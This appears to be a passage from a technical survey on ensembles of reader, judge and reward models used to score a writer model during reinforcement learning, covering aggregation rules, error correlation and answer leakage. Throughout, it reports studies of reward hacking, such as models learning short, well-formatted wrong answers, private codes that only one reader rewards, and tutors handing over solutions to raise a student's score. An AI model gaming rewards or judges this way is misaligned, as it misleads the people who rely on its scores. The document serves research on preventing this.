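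A milder version averages each reader's scores over many texts, then takes the lowest average. Suppose one reader scores two texts at 0.9 and 0.5, and another scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. Taking the minimum for each text gives an average of 0.5, as if a single reader had scored both texts at 0.5. Averaging first gives 0.7 and also removes some noise. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to one reward model. The method looks for the least favorable plausible version of that model for the policy's outputs as a whole, and the paper proves that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each output separately.

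### Putting readers on a common scale

A mean of raw scores gives more influence to readers whose scores vary more. If one reader's success rate ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across captions and another's ranges from 0.48 to 0.52, the first reader largely determines which captions get the highest reward. This may be reasonable if the first reader is better at telling good captions from bad ones, but its scores may also be more erratic.

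One correction is to standardize each reader separately:

zᵢ(t) = (rᵢ(t) − average of rᵢ over the group)/(standard deviation of rᵢ over the group)

The rule then adds up the zᵢ. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *GDPO* for training with several rewards, such as correctness and format. Ordinary GRPO adds up the rewards before standardizing, which can erase differences. Suppose a group has two texts, and the first fails with both of two readers. GRPO gives the texts −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second text succeeds with one reader or both. Standardizing each reader's scores first gives ±0.71 if it succeeds with one and ±1.41 if it succeeds with both, so success with both has twice the effect. *GDPO* also rescales the results across the whole training batch, which keeps this difference.

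*BalCapRL* (2026) uses a variant of this method for image captioning with several rewards and proves that summing the rewards first loses information about the trade-offs between them.

For an ensemble of readers, though, standardizing each reader's scores also changes what the mean rewards. If a group contains only texts A and B, each reader's standardized scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so their sum is a majority vote. Readers 1 and 2 score B higher and the other three score A higher, so A wins, even though the raw mean ranked B first. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO has the same effect when a randomly drawn reader scores the group, so a random draw matches the raw mean on average only if the training algorithm leaves out that division. Larger groups keep more information about the size of the differences.

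Standardizing can also amplify noise. A reader too weak to use any of the texts will still get slightly different scores by chance, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes those differences as large as other readers' differences. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead take each judge's average and scale from a separate calibration set. These fixed values don't depend on chance variation in one small group of texts, though they may go out of date as the writer changes.

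Putting scores on a common scale doesn't stop the writer from pursuing whichever one is easiest to raise. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with a reward that weighted accuracy, format and length equally. Over five training steps, the model learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, so the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

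Their remedy gives more weight to rewards that are low compared with the others, unstable, or no longer improving. It bases the weights on running averages, so a single unlucky score has little effect. With one Qwen model, accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks averaged 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for equal weights and 55.9% before training. However, the model did worse on the easier goals, with format compliance at 70%, compared with 94% for equal weights. The benefit would probably be smaller for a reader ensemble, because readers attempting the same task conflict less than accuracy and brevity do.

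### The first tests with reward models

The best-known comparison of these rules, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), used reward models instead of readers. Following Gao and colleagues' design, the team used a gold reward model with seven billion parameters to compare pairs of answers to about 46,000 instructions, then trained smaller reward models on the results. Because human raters often disagree, the team also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

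Each ensemble had five reward models built on the same pretrained base and trained on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. They used best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

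With best-of-n and clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, and overoptimization occurred under the mean but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered its final score. The ensemble and the KL penalty therefore worked best together, because the ensemble reduced some falsely high rewards and the KL penalty limited how far training could move the model toward others.

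The reward models' disagreement during training fits this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the model was trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean had led the model toward answers that some reward models overrated.

Ensembles of four and five did about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. The largest reward models had only 1.3 billion parameters, so these results are only a starting point for current practice.

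### Newer comparisons favor no single rule

Later work suggests that the advantage of cautious rules is less general. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing an answer based on five judges' scores. For each of 120 test problems in school mathematics, a small language model wrote 32 answers and each rule picked one. The mean picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a weighting based on the judges' correlated errors each did so 10.8% of the time, and the best single judge 7.5%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

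On average, five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. But only about 3% of the small model's answers were right, so most problems didn't give the judges both right and wrong answers to choose between. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate difference between the rules for combining scores.

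In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested a different response to disagreement. Two judges rate each answer against a list of criteria, and if their ratings differ by more than a threshold, the answer's reward becomes the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. GRPO then makes the answer neither more nor less likely, whereas a variance penalty pushes the model away from it. In the example, a threshold of 0.30 would drop text B, whose scores span 0.48, and keep A and C.

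The team trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, which measures the quality of answers about health. The model scored 0.296 when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only judge in training and 0.338 when DeepSeek-V3.1 was. Training on the mean of the two judges' scores gave 0.307, and dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised this to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from using DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, dropping the answers they disagreed on most, and giving more weight to whichever judge was more certain of its rating.

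These gains depend heavily on the settings. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, dropping without the certainty weights scored 0.295, below the 0.338 and 0.339 from either judge alone. Only one of four thresholds tested on a smaller set of questions beat the plain mean, and raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.273. On difficult science questions, the advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant. Liu, Harrington and colleagues point out that dropping can also discard a case in which one judge has correctly noticed a problem.

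Votes have a similar limitation. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. A majority vote of the three best judges was about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

Averaging logarithms can also fail. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics by asking four language models from different developers whether each answer was correct, and averaging the log-probabilities of "Yes". The reward was smoother than with one evaluator. But with long training, accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model found wrong answers that most of the evaluators accepted. These wrong answers resemble text C, where the readers agree, so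 a rule for combining their scores has no disagreement to use.

None of these experiments used readers that attempt a task. A reader's measured success rate varies by chance from one set of attempts to the next, while a reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time. The minimum is therefore likely to do worse with readers than with reward models unless each reader makes many attempts. The mean is a sensible default, with the minimum and the spread also reported so that texts like B are noticed.

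### What several readers cost

A training step with 256 images, eight captions per image and four questions per caption requires 8,192 calls with one reader and 40,960 with five. Each call takes little computing time compared with writing a caption if the answer is a single letter, but if the readers have to reason at length, they can take more computing time than the writer.

Using several reward models also takes more memory. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that ten separate reward models based on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model need about 90 GB, while ten small output layers on one shared model need 9.34 GB. But sharing nearly all the weights is risky for a reader ensemble, as the dropout copies in the picture game showed. Small adapters on a shared model also save memory, but each adapter still has to process every text, as Zhang, Ton and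 colleagues note.

Drawing one reader at a time avoids both problems. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) compared this with averaging by training Llama-3-8B with four reward models. Drawing a reward model at random for each batch gave an average accuracy of 74.7% on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 73.7% for the mean of the four scores. Choosing the training examples on which the reward models' rankings agreed most gave 75.4%. The mean may have done worse partly because the raw scores were on different scales, which doesn't affect rankings.

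One method learns which reward model to use for each batch from how well the language model learns from that reward model's rankings. It reached 76.3% in about half the training time of the averaged ensemble. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) points out that prompts in the same batch may suit different reward models, and that the method starts without any information about their strengths. In an ensemble of readers, a method that favors the readers a writer learns from most easily may also underuse the ones that expose the writer's private code.

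Drawing one reader at random also saves less than it seems to if each reader makes several attempts. Suppose text B gets ten attempts. If one randomly drawn reader makes all ten, the result typically misses the five-reader mean by about 0.25, mostly because the readers differ so much. If each of the five readers makes two attempts, the typical error is about 0.13 with the same number of calls. Spreading the attempts across all the readers is therefore better when they fit in memory.

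## Which differences between readers make an ensemble stronger

Another reader is worth adding only if it makes different errors from the readers already in the ensemble. The dropout copies in the picture game were not worth adding, because they all reacted to the nonsense in nearly the same way. Readers can differ in their fine-tuning seed, their pretraining run, their developer and design, their size, and what happened to them during training. Some of these differences help much more than others.

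### The effective number of readers

Suppose that each of k readers scores texts with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two readers have a correlation of r. The error of their mean score then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/k. The effective number of readers is the number of independent readers whose mean would be equally accurate:

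k_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

When r = 0, every reader counts in full, and when r = 1, any number of readers counts as one. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household or on the same street tend to give similar answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their majority label counted as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391:

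9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391 = 2.56. Panels of five reached 1.96 on average, so four more judges added only 0.22.

All nine judges got the same 51 pairs wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

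The judges' errors could coincide just because some sentence pairs are hard for everyone. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation.

The effective number measures how well averaging cancels errors on a fixed set of items. But training moves the writer toward texts the ensemble overrates, and these may be the texts on which the readers make the same errors. An effective number measured before training may therefore be too high.

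### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining runs

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and three billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of size and task.

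The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers as an assistant, and summarizing news articles. For the first two, the reward models learned from people's preferences between two texts. For the third, the reward depended only on whether the summary was factually consistent with the article.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed more when one reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries and the others scored its choice. With the three-billion-parameter models, the average score before selection was 0.67. The chosen summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that chose them, 2.63 from models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models from other runs.

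When models share a pretraining run, each overrates outputs that the others score highly. Their scores showed 89% of the apparent gain, compared with 76% for models from other runs. With the smallest models, the figures were 94% and 80%, so using larger models did not close the gap.

Changing the fine-tuning seed can make reward models' errors independent only if those errors arise during fine-tuning. Reward models from one pretraining run all start from the same internal representation of language, so any flaw in it can affect all of them. A new pretraining run changes that representation too, even with the same architecture and source of text.

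Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models that either shared one pretraining run or came from five different runs. For each ensemble, they picked the output with the highest mean score from 64 Reddit summaries or 32 assistant answers. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model rated that output above one from the starting model.

| Task | Parameters | One reward model | Five from one run | Five from different runs |
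|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant answers | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant answers | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles from different pretraining runs did better than those from a single run in every row, though by only one to four percentage points. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, the worst aggregation rule with different runs (88.3%) still beat the best rule with a single run (87.3%).

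Reinforcement learning moved the language model further from its starting point, and here the type of ensemble sometimes mattered much more. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, the team lowered the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger reward model's score for the answers then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used one reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five from one run, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 with five from different runs.

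This advantage varied. On Reddit summaries with the weakest penalty, the medium-sized models scored 1.43 alone, 1.56 with five from one run and 2.04 with five from different runs. The largest models scored 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37 in the same three setups, so using different runs added almost nothing to the gain from having five models.

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it could make the same errors. The team therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models using PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those data, as the judge. Ensembles again beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization. On the assistant task, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly when choosing the best of 32 answers.

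These results also help interpret the more favorable results from Coste and colleagues. Their five reward models shared one pretrained base, so they formed the weaker kind of ensemble. Their gold labels also came from a model instead of people.

### Faults that survived five pretraining runs

Even the ensembles from different runs rewarded some obvious faults. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original post also doubled.

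News summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false. Ensembles brought little improvement on this task, and it hardly mattered whether their members shared a pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model led to the same simple strategy.

In each case, most of the individual reward models showed the same tendency as the ensemble. Using different random seeds didn't help because the models had learned to associate the same features with quality. They all had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and data for each task, so an ensemble of models from different developers might do better.

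### Model families

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such groupings matter by comparing the mistakes of more than 350 models. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by HuggingFace, a site that hosts open models, had 349 models and about 12,000 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and about 14,000 questions.

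For each pair of models, the team took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. They didn't use overall agreement because it is high for any two accurate models, since both are usually right. They then used a regression to estimate how much the rate of shared wrong answers rises when two models have something in common. The table gives these effects in percentage points.

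| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | +7.6 | not estimated |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Even models from different developers made many of the same mistakes. On Helm, the effect of accuracy on error similarity was about six times that of a shared developer. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, the more accurate models again made more similar errors, and the effect of a shared developer was not statistically significant.

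Models from different developers can also be connected. On Helm, a Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

The comparison with random answers probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would often agree on them. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will also agree on the same "mistake", which may partly explain why accuracy and agreement rise together. The cause matters less for a reader ensemble, because a wrong key or a tempting option will distort the reward from all the readers.

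Family had an even smaller effect among Kohli's judges. The error correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI models and 0.435 between the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.389 between judges from different families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different developers, and the highest was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, while dropping two judges at random would have left it at about 2.09. The best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items, so choosing for accuracy cancelled any benefit of having one judge per family. On a second task, where judges chose the better of two answers, sharing a family raised the correlation between judges by 0.109, more than on the first task.

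*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no benefit from using models from different families. Shared errors exceeded the level expected from independent models by 10.3 percentage points for pairs with the same pretraining lineage and by 11.6 points for pairs with different lineages.

The larger effects on the HuggingFace leaderboard may come from its many open models, some of which are probably fine-tuned from the same base. It is sensible to avoid combining such closely related models in an ensemble, but even then, using models from seven developers is weak evidence that each makes different errors.

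However, these three studies used ordinary questions, not ones optimized to exploit a particular model. The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* also looked almost interchangeable on ordinary data, but differed on outputs selected using one of them. Model family may therefore matter more for a writer's private code than for common mistakes. For example, the prompts optimized for BERT-base almost always failed with GPT-2. Different families also split text into different tokens, so a trick that relies on one model's tokens may fail with another's.

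### Size and ability

Readers of different sizes are likely to fail for different reasons. A small reader may miss an inference that the text leaves out, while a large one can fill the gap from its own knowledge, so a small reader is more useful for finding omissions. Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size had more similar errors, even after accounting for developer, architecture and accuracy.

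There is little direct evidence on how the reader's size affects a writer. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) trained a model to rewrite worked solutions for a student model, using one of three readers to supply the reward. In all three cases, the rewritten solutions went to the same student, Llama3.2-3B, whose average scores are shown in the table.

| Tasks | Reward from Llama3.2-3B | Reward from Qwen2.5-7B | Reward from Llama3.2-1B |
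|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.92 | 33.02 | 32.26 |
| General tasks | 55.83 | 55.24 | 55.13 |

The matching reader gave the best result, but the others were close. The larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller model from the student's own family, so a shared family did not guarantee better transfer. No run combined several readers.

A low error correlation is useful only if the readers are also reasonably accurate, so correlation alone can make weak readers look more valuable than they are. Two models that guess at random have uncorrelated errors, but their scores contain no information about the text. Suppose one ensemble has five readers with an error correlation of 0.6, which makes it worth 1.47 independent readers. A second ensemble of five has a correlation of 0.2 and is worth 2.78, but its readers' errors have twice the standard deviation. Each reader's error variance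 is therefore four times as large, and the variance of the second ensemble's mean score is about twice as high.

### Architecture

*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) examined whether one writer can serve readers with different internal designs. The team used seven image-processing networks, four convolutional networks and three transformers. Most had learned from the labels of the same image collection, but one had used a different collection and another had learned without labels. The team kept the networks frozen and trained only small added layers for sending and receiving messages.

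The writer saw a target image and sent a list of 16 or 64 numbers, and the reader had to find the target among 64 images. When all seven networks trained together, each as both a writer and a reader, accuracy with 64-number messages averaged 98.2% over the 49 possible pairings. A new network could then join by training only its added layers. It always reached at least 90% accuracy with 64-number messages, and it learned faster than a whole group training from scratch.

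The shared code worked less well on unfamiliar images. On types of object absent from training, pairs with the same architecture scored 94.8%, pairs with different architectures 82.2%, and the full group 72.2%. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the scores were 98.1%, 48.1% and 38.3% respectively. The full group's results varied greatly between pairings. Mahaut and colleagues suspect that different networks are less likely to settle on the fine visual details needed to tell such similar images apart.

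Using readers with different architectures may therefore discourage a private code by favoring features that every network can detect, but it may also lose details that only some readers can use. The evidence is indirect, because the messages were lists of numbers that the readers learned to interpret, whereas a frozen language model has already been trained on the language the writer uses.

### Training history

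Readers with the same architecture can also differ in how much they have learned. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, expected a writer to develop a clearer language if it had to keep teaching new readers. Their writer described one of 32 colored shapes with two symbols from a set of eight, and the reader chose among five shapes. This reader learned together with the writer, unlike the frozen readers in earlier sections.

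Every 6,000 training steps, the team replaced the reader with an untrained one, for a total of 50 readers. They then froze the writer and measured how quickly 30 new readers learned its language. Learning was faster than when the writer had trained with a single reader. The language was also more systematic, meaning that similar shapes had more similar messages. The correlation that measures this was 0.59 with replacements and 0.51 without.

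Training the writer with a group of readers who had different amounts of experience helped less than using one reader at a time. Li and Bowling trained the writer with two or ten readers at once, reset the readers at staggered times, and rewarded the writer with their mean score. The correlation was 0.57 with two readers and about 0.56 with ten, and new readers learned the language more slowly than after training with one reader at a time.

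The training curves suggest why. Replacing the only reader cut the success rate to 20%, the level of random guessing, so the writer had to adapt. Replacing one of ten cut it only to about 82%, because the other nine could still decode the old language. When the team reset all ten at once, the correlation rose to 0.59 again.

An unusual reader can thus have little influence on the mean score when most of the ensemble already understands the writer. Giving low scores more weight might preserve that reader's influence, but the experiment tested only the mean.

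Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, used simultaneous resets in a different game, about the physical properties of balls in videos. The writer models trained with three readers, all reset every 40 passes through the data. Different positions in the message came to stand for different properties in 54% of runs with resets and 20% of runs without them. Accuracy on new combinations of properties hardly changed.

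Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, varied learning speed instead. At each step they paired a random writer with a random reader from groups of up to 20 each, and both learned from the result. When all the models learned at the same speed, larger groups did not produce more systematic languages, and their messages for a given object became less consistent.

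Rita and colleagues then gave each model its own probability of learning from any one step, so that some learned quickly and others slowly. With this change, larger groups helped. Going from two writers and two readers to 20 of each made the languages 22% more systematic on average, and results varied less between runs. They suggest that slow readers caused the improvement, because a writer has to keep its language simple for them.

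Even so, the best small group, with two fast-learning writers and two slow-learning readers, produced a better language than any larger mixed group. This suggests that the right kind of reader mattered more than variety.

The comparison between a frozen reader and the slowest possible learner has limits. The readers in these games started with no language and gave the writers no information about English, and in the picture game a frozen reader still rewarded nonsense. The studies of training history show that differences in experience can shape a new language, but not that adding older or less-trained checkpoints to an ensemble of language models would prevent overfitting.

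### Readers that imitate human learners

If the text is meant for people, a reader model can also learn from records of people's mistakes. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such readers for chess, English writing and mathematics. They first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on records from many learners in one subject, then trained a separate small adapter for each of 60 individuals.

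The team measured the simulated students' fidelity (how well they reproduce what the real students did, mistakes included) and responsiveness (how often they correct a wrong answer after reading a tutor's guidance). In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 instructed to imitate the player. After guidance, they corrected 91% of wrong moves, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. A capable general model playing a student is therefore a poor substitute for a reader trained on students' records.

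High responsiveness is not necessarily realistic. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance in the training data and the target was always the correct answer, so the data did not show whether the real player would have understood the guidance. A simulator that corrects itself too easily could reward explanations that would leave a person confused.

The team also used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor explained a player's mistake, the frozen simulator chose a new move, and a chess program measured the improvement. Experienced players then rated the tutors without knowing which was which. They found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 75.7% before reinforcement learning and 71.6% after training with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. On a scale from one to five, they rated the quality of its guidance 3.31, compared with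 2.99 before reinforcement learning and 3.08 after training with GPT-5.4.

The reward in the first case also included separate scores for teaching style and for describing the board correctly, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. These scores may explain much of the gain in accuracy, so the experiment does not show how much a more faithful student helps. The experiment also used one simulator trained on many players instead of an ensemble. Simulators of 30 individual players would make different chess mistakes, but because they would be adapters on one base model, they could still all respond to odd text as that model does.

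### Measuring error correlation on a pilot set

Since developer names and model sizes predict shared errors only roughly, it is better to test candidate readers on a pilot set before training. Kohli's method needs only a record of whether each model was right or wrong on each item. For two readers A and B, the correlation between these records is

φ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B)/√(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

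Here p_A and p_B are the two readers' error rates and p_AB is the share of items on which both are wrong. Suppose A is wrong on 30% of the items, B on 40%, and both on 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 12%, so φ is (0.20 − 0.12)/0.224 = 0.36. The average of φ over all pairs is the r in the formula for the effective number of readers. In Kohli's data, the estimate became stable at about 200 to 300 items.

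The choice of items matters at least as much as their number. A pilot set for readers should include good texts and deliberately bad ones, such as captions with the key detail removed, false explanations and nonsense. A reader makes an error when it fails with a good text or succeeds with a bad one, and the second kind is the one a writer can exploit. Texts from a writer trained briefly against a single reader are also worth adding, because *Helping or Herding?* found the clearest differences on selected outputs. As in training, the set should leave out tasks that a reader can solve without the text.

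Two readers whose errors have a low correlation can still be wrong on many of the same items. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes this point and uses the double-fault rate, the share of items on which both models are wrong, which is 20% in the example above. A more accurate pair of readers might each be wrong on 10% of the items and both wrong on 5%. Their φ would be higher, at 0.44, but they would share only a quarter as many errors. Both φ and the double-fault rate are needed, and for multiple-choice tasks it also helps to count how often two readers choose the same wrong option.

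Random variation can make readers look more independent than they are. If a reader sometimes fails by chance, those failures will not coincide with another reader's, which lowers φ. Running each reader several times per item, or always taking its most likely answer, reduces this effect.

Choosing readers by their measured errors can save a lot of computing. Among Kohli's nine judges, the least correlated pair was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, with a φ of 0.161. Together they were equivalent to 1.72 independent judges, slightly more than an average group of three. The best group of five was equivalent to 2.17, almost the same as all nine. Testing nine readers once on 300 texts takes 2,700 calls, about a third of the 8,192 that one training step with a single reader took in the earlier example.

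The chosen group should then be tested on a second set of items, because the lowest of many measured correlations is likely to be partly due to luck. Kohli saw a similar problem when using the correlations to weight the judges' votes. The weights raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on one task but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another.

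## Errors that every reader shares

All five readers gave text C in the earlier example a score of 0.95. If they all overrate it, no aggregation rule lowers its reward. A held-out reader with the same fault would also give it 0.95, which would seem to confirm that the text is good.

Afrin and Shihab give a proof of this limit for judges, and the same mathematics applies to readers' success rates. In the simplest case, each score has three parts:

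rᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

Here q is the text's true quality, c is an error common to all the readers, and uᵢ is an error that only reader i makes. If these errors are independent, the error in the mean score of n readers has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/n. The expected variance among the readers' scores, which measures their disagreement, is Var(u) × (n − 1)/n.

If the shared error c and each reader's own error u both have a variance of 0.01, the mean of five readers has an error variance of 0.012, and using fifty readers only reduces it to 0.0102. If the variance of c rises to 0.04, the error variance for five readers rises to 0.042, but their disagreement stays at 0.008. Adding any number to the quality q and subtracting it from c leaves every score the same, so the scores alone can't show how much of a high mean is quality and how much is shared error.

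A shared error that raises the scores of all captions of a picture equally does no harm in training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. A shared error that raises some captions' scores more than others' is harmful, because training then favors those captions. Suppose the shared errors follow a normal distribution with a variance of 0.01, and there are so many readers that their individual errors cancel. By Afrin and Shihab's bound, the score of the highest-scoring caption out of 32 then overstates its quality by at most 0.26 on average, and out of 1,024 by at most 0.37.

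### Answer leakage

Answer leakage occurs when text raises a reader's score by giving away the answer instead of conveying understanding. Suppose a writer has to explain how to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085. Any reader that can copy a number, whatever its size or developer, will get full marks from the text "the answer is 53". Leakage is a problem when the text should teach, explain or give a hint, but it matters less for captions, which should contain the answers to questions about the picture.

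Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed an early correction. Their readers saw a question and an explanation, and tried to predict the answer that the explanation was meant to support. The team also showed the readers the explanation without the question. If a reader could still predict the answer, the explanation counted as leaking. They then averaged the lift separately for the two groups and gave both groups equal weight:

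LAS = ½ × (average lift of leaking explanations + average lift of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The overall lift is 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5. Discarding the leaking explanations would lose most of the data, since about 85% of human explanations leaked on one dataset and 97% on another.

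Correcting for leakage can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, readers predicted 92.3% of answers with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. After the correction, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones scored 14.7. Hase and colleagues also penalized leakage in training. This reduced one model's leakage rate from 86% to 75%, but only one of the four changes in adjusted score with that training method was statistically significant.

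For mathematics, a program can check for leaked answers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) checks whether the part of a reasoning trace given to the reader states the correct answer in a phrase such as "the final answer is". If it does, the trace gets no credit for the reader's success. This check misses explanations that leave the reader only a trivial last step.

### Teaching and telling

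Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, studied leakage in conversations between a tutor model and a frozen student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their reward was the student's learning gain, the rise in its success rate as a share of the possible rise. A student that goes from 25% to 55% has a gain of 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. If the student takes the test on the same problem with the conversation still in view, the tutor can maximize this gain by stating the answer. Macina and colleagues propose three conditions for a reward that favors teaching:

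- Transfer: the test uses a new problem that needs the same method. After a lesson on 85,085, the student might have to find the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50.
- Student's notes only: during the test, a placeholder replaces everything the tutor said, so the student can use only what it wrote itself.
- A cost for telling: the tutor gets a reward of −0.2, whatever the gain, if it says something false or hands over the solution. A judge model decides both questions.

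The team trained a tutor with four billion parameters under all three conditions, then trained versions with one condition removed. The table shows the student's gain on new problems, how often the tutor gave the student the solution, and how often a separate reward model scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's in recorded lessons.

| Training | Gain on new problems | Solution handed over | Preferred to the teacher |
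|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No cost for telling | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The gain is almost the same in every row, although the tutor trained with no penalty for giving away the solution did so about twice as often as the one trained under all three conditions. Macina and colleagues explain that the frozen student gains about as much from copying a solution as from working it out. With a new problem and the tutor's turns hidden, giving away the solution no longer raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either, so training doesn't discourage it.

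The 13% in the third row is unreliable because 27% of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty, and an empty turn can't reveal anything. The experiment also used only one training run per version, so it suggests what each condition does but doesn't show that all three are necessary.

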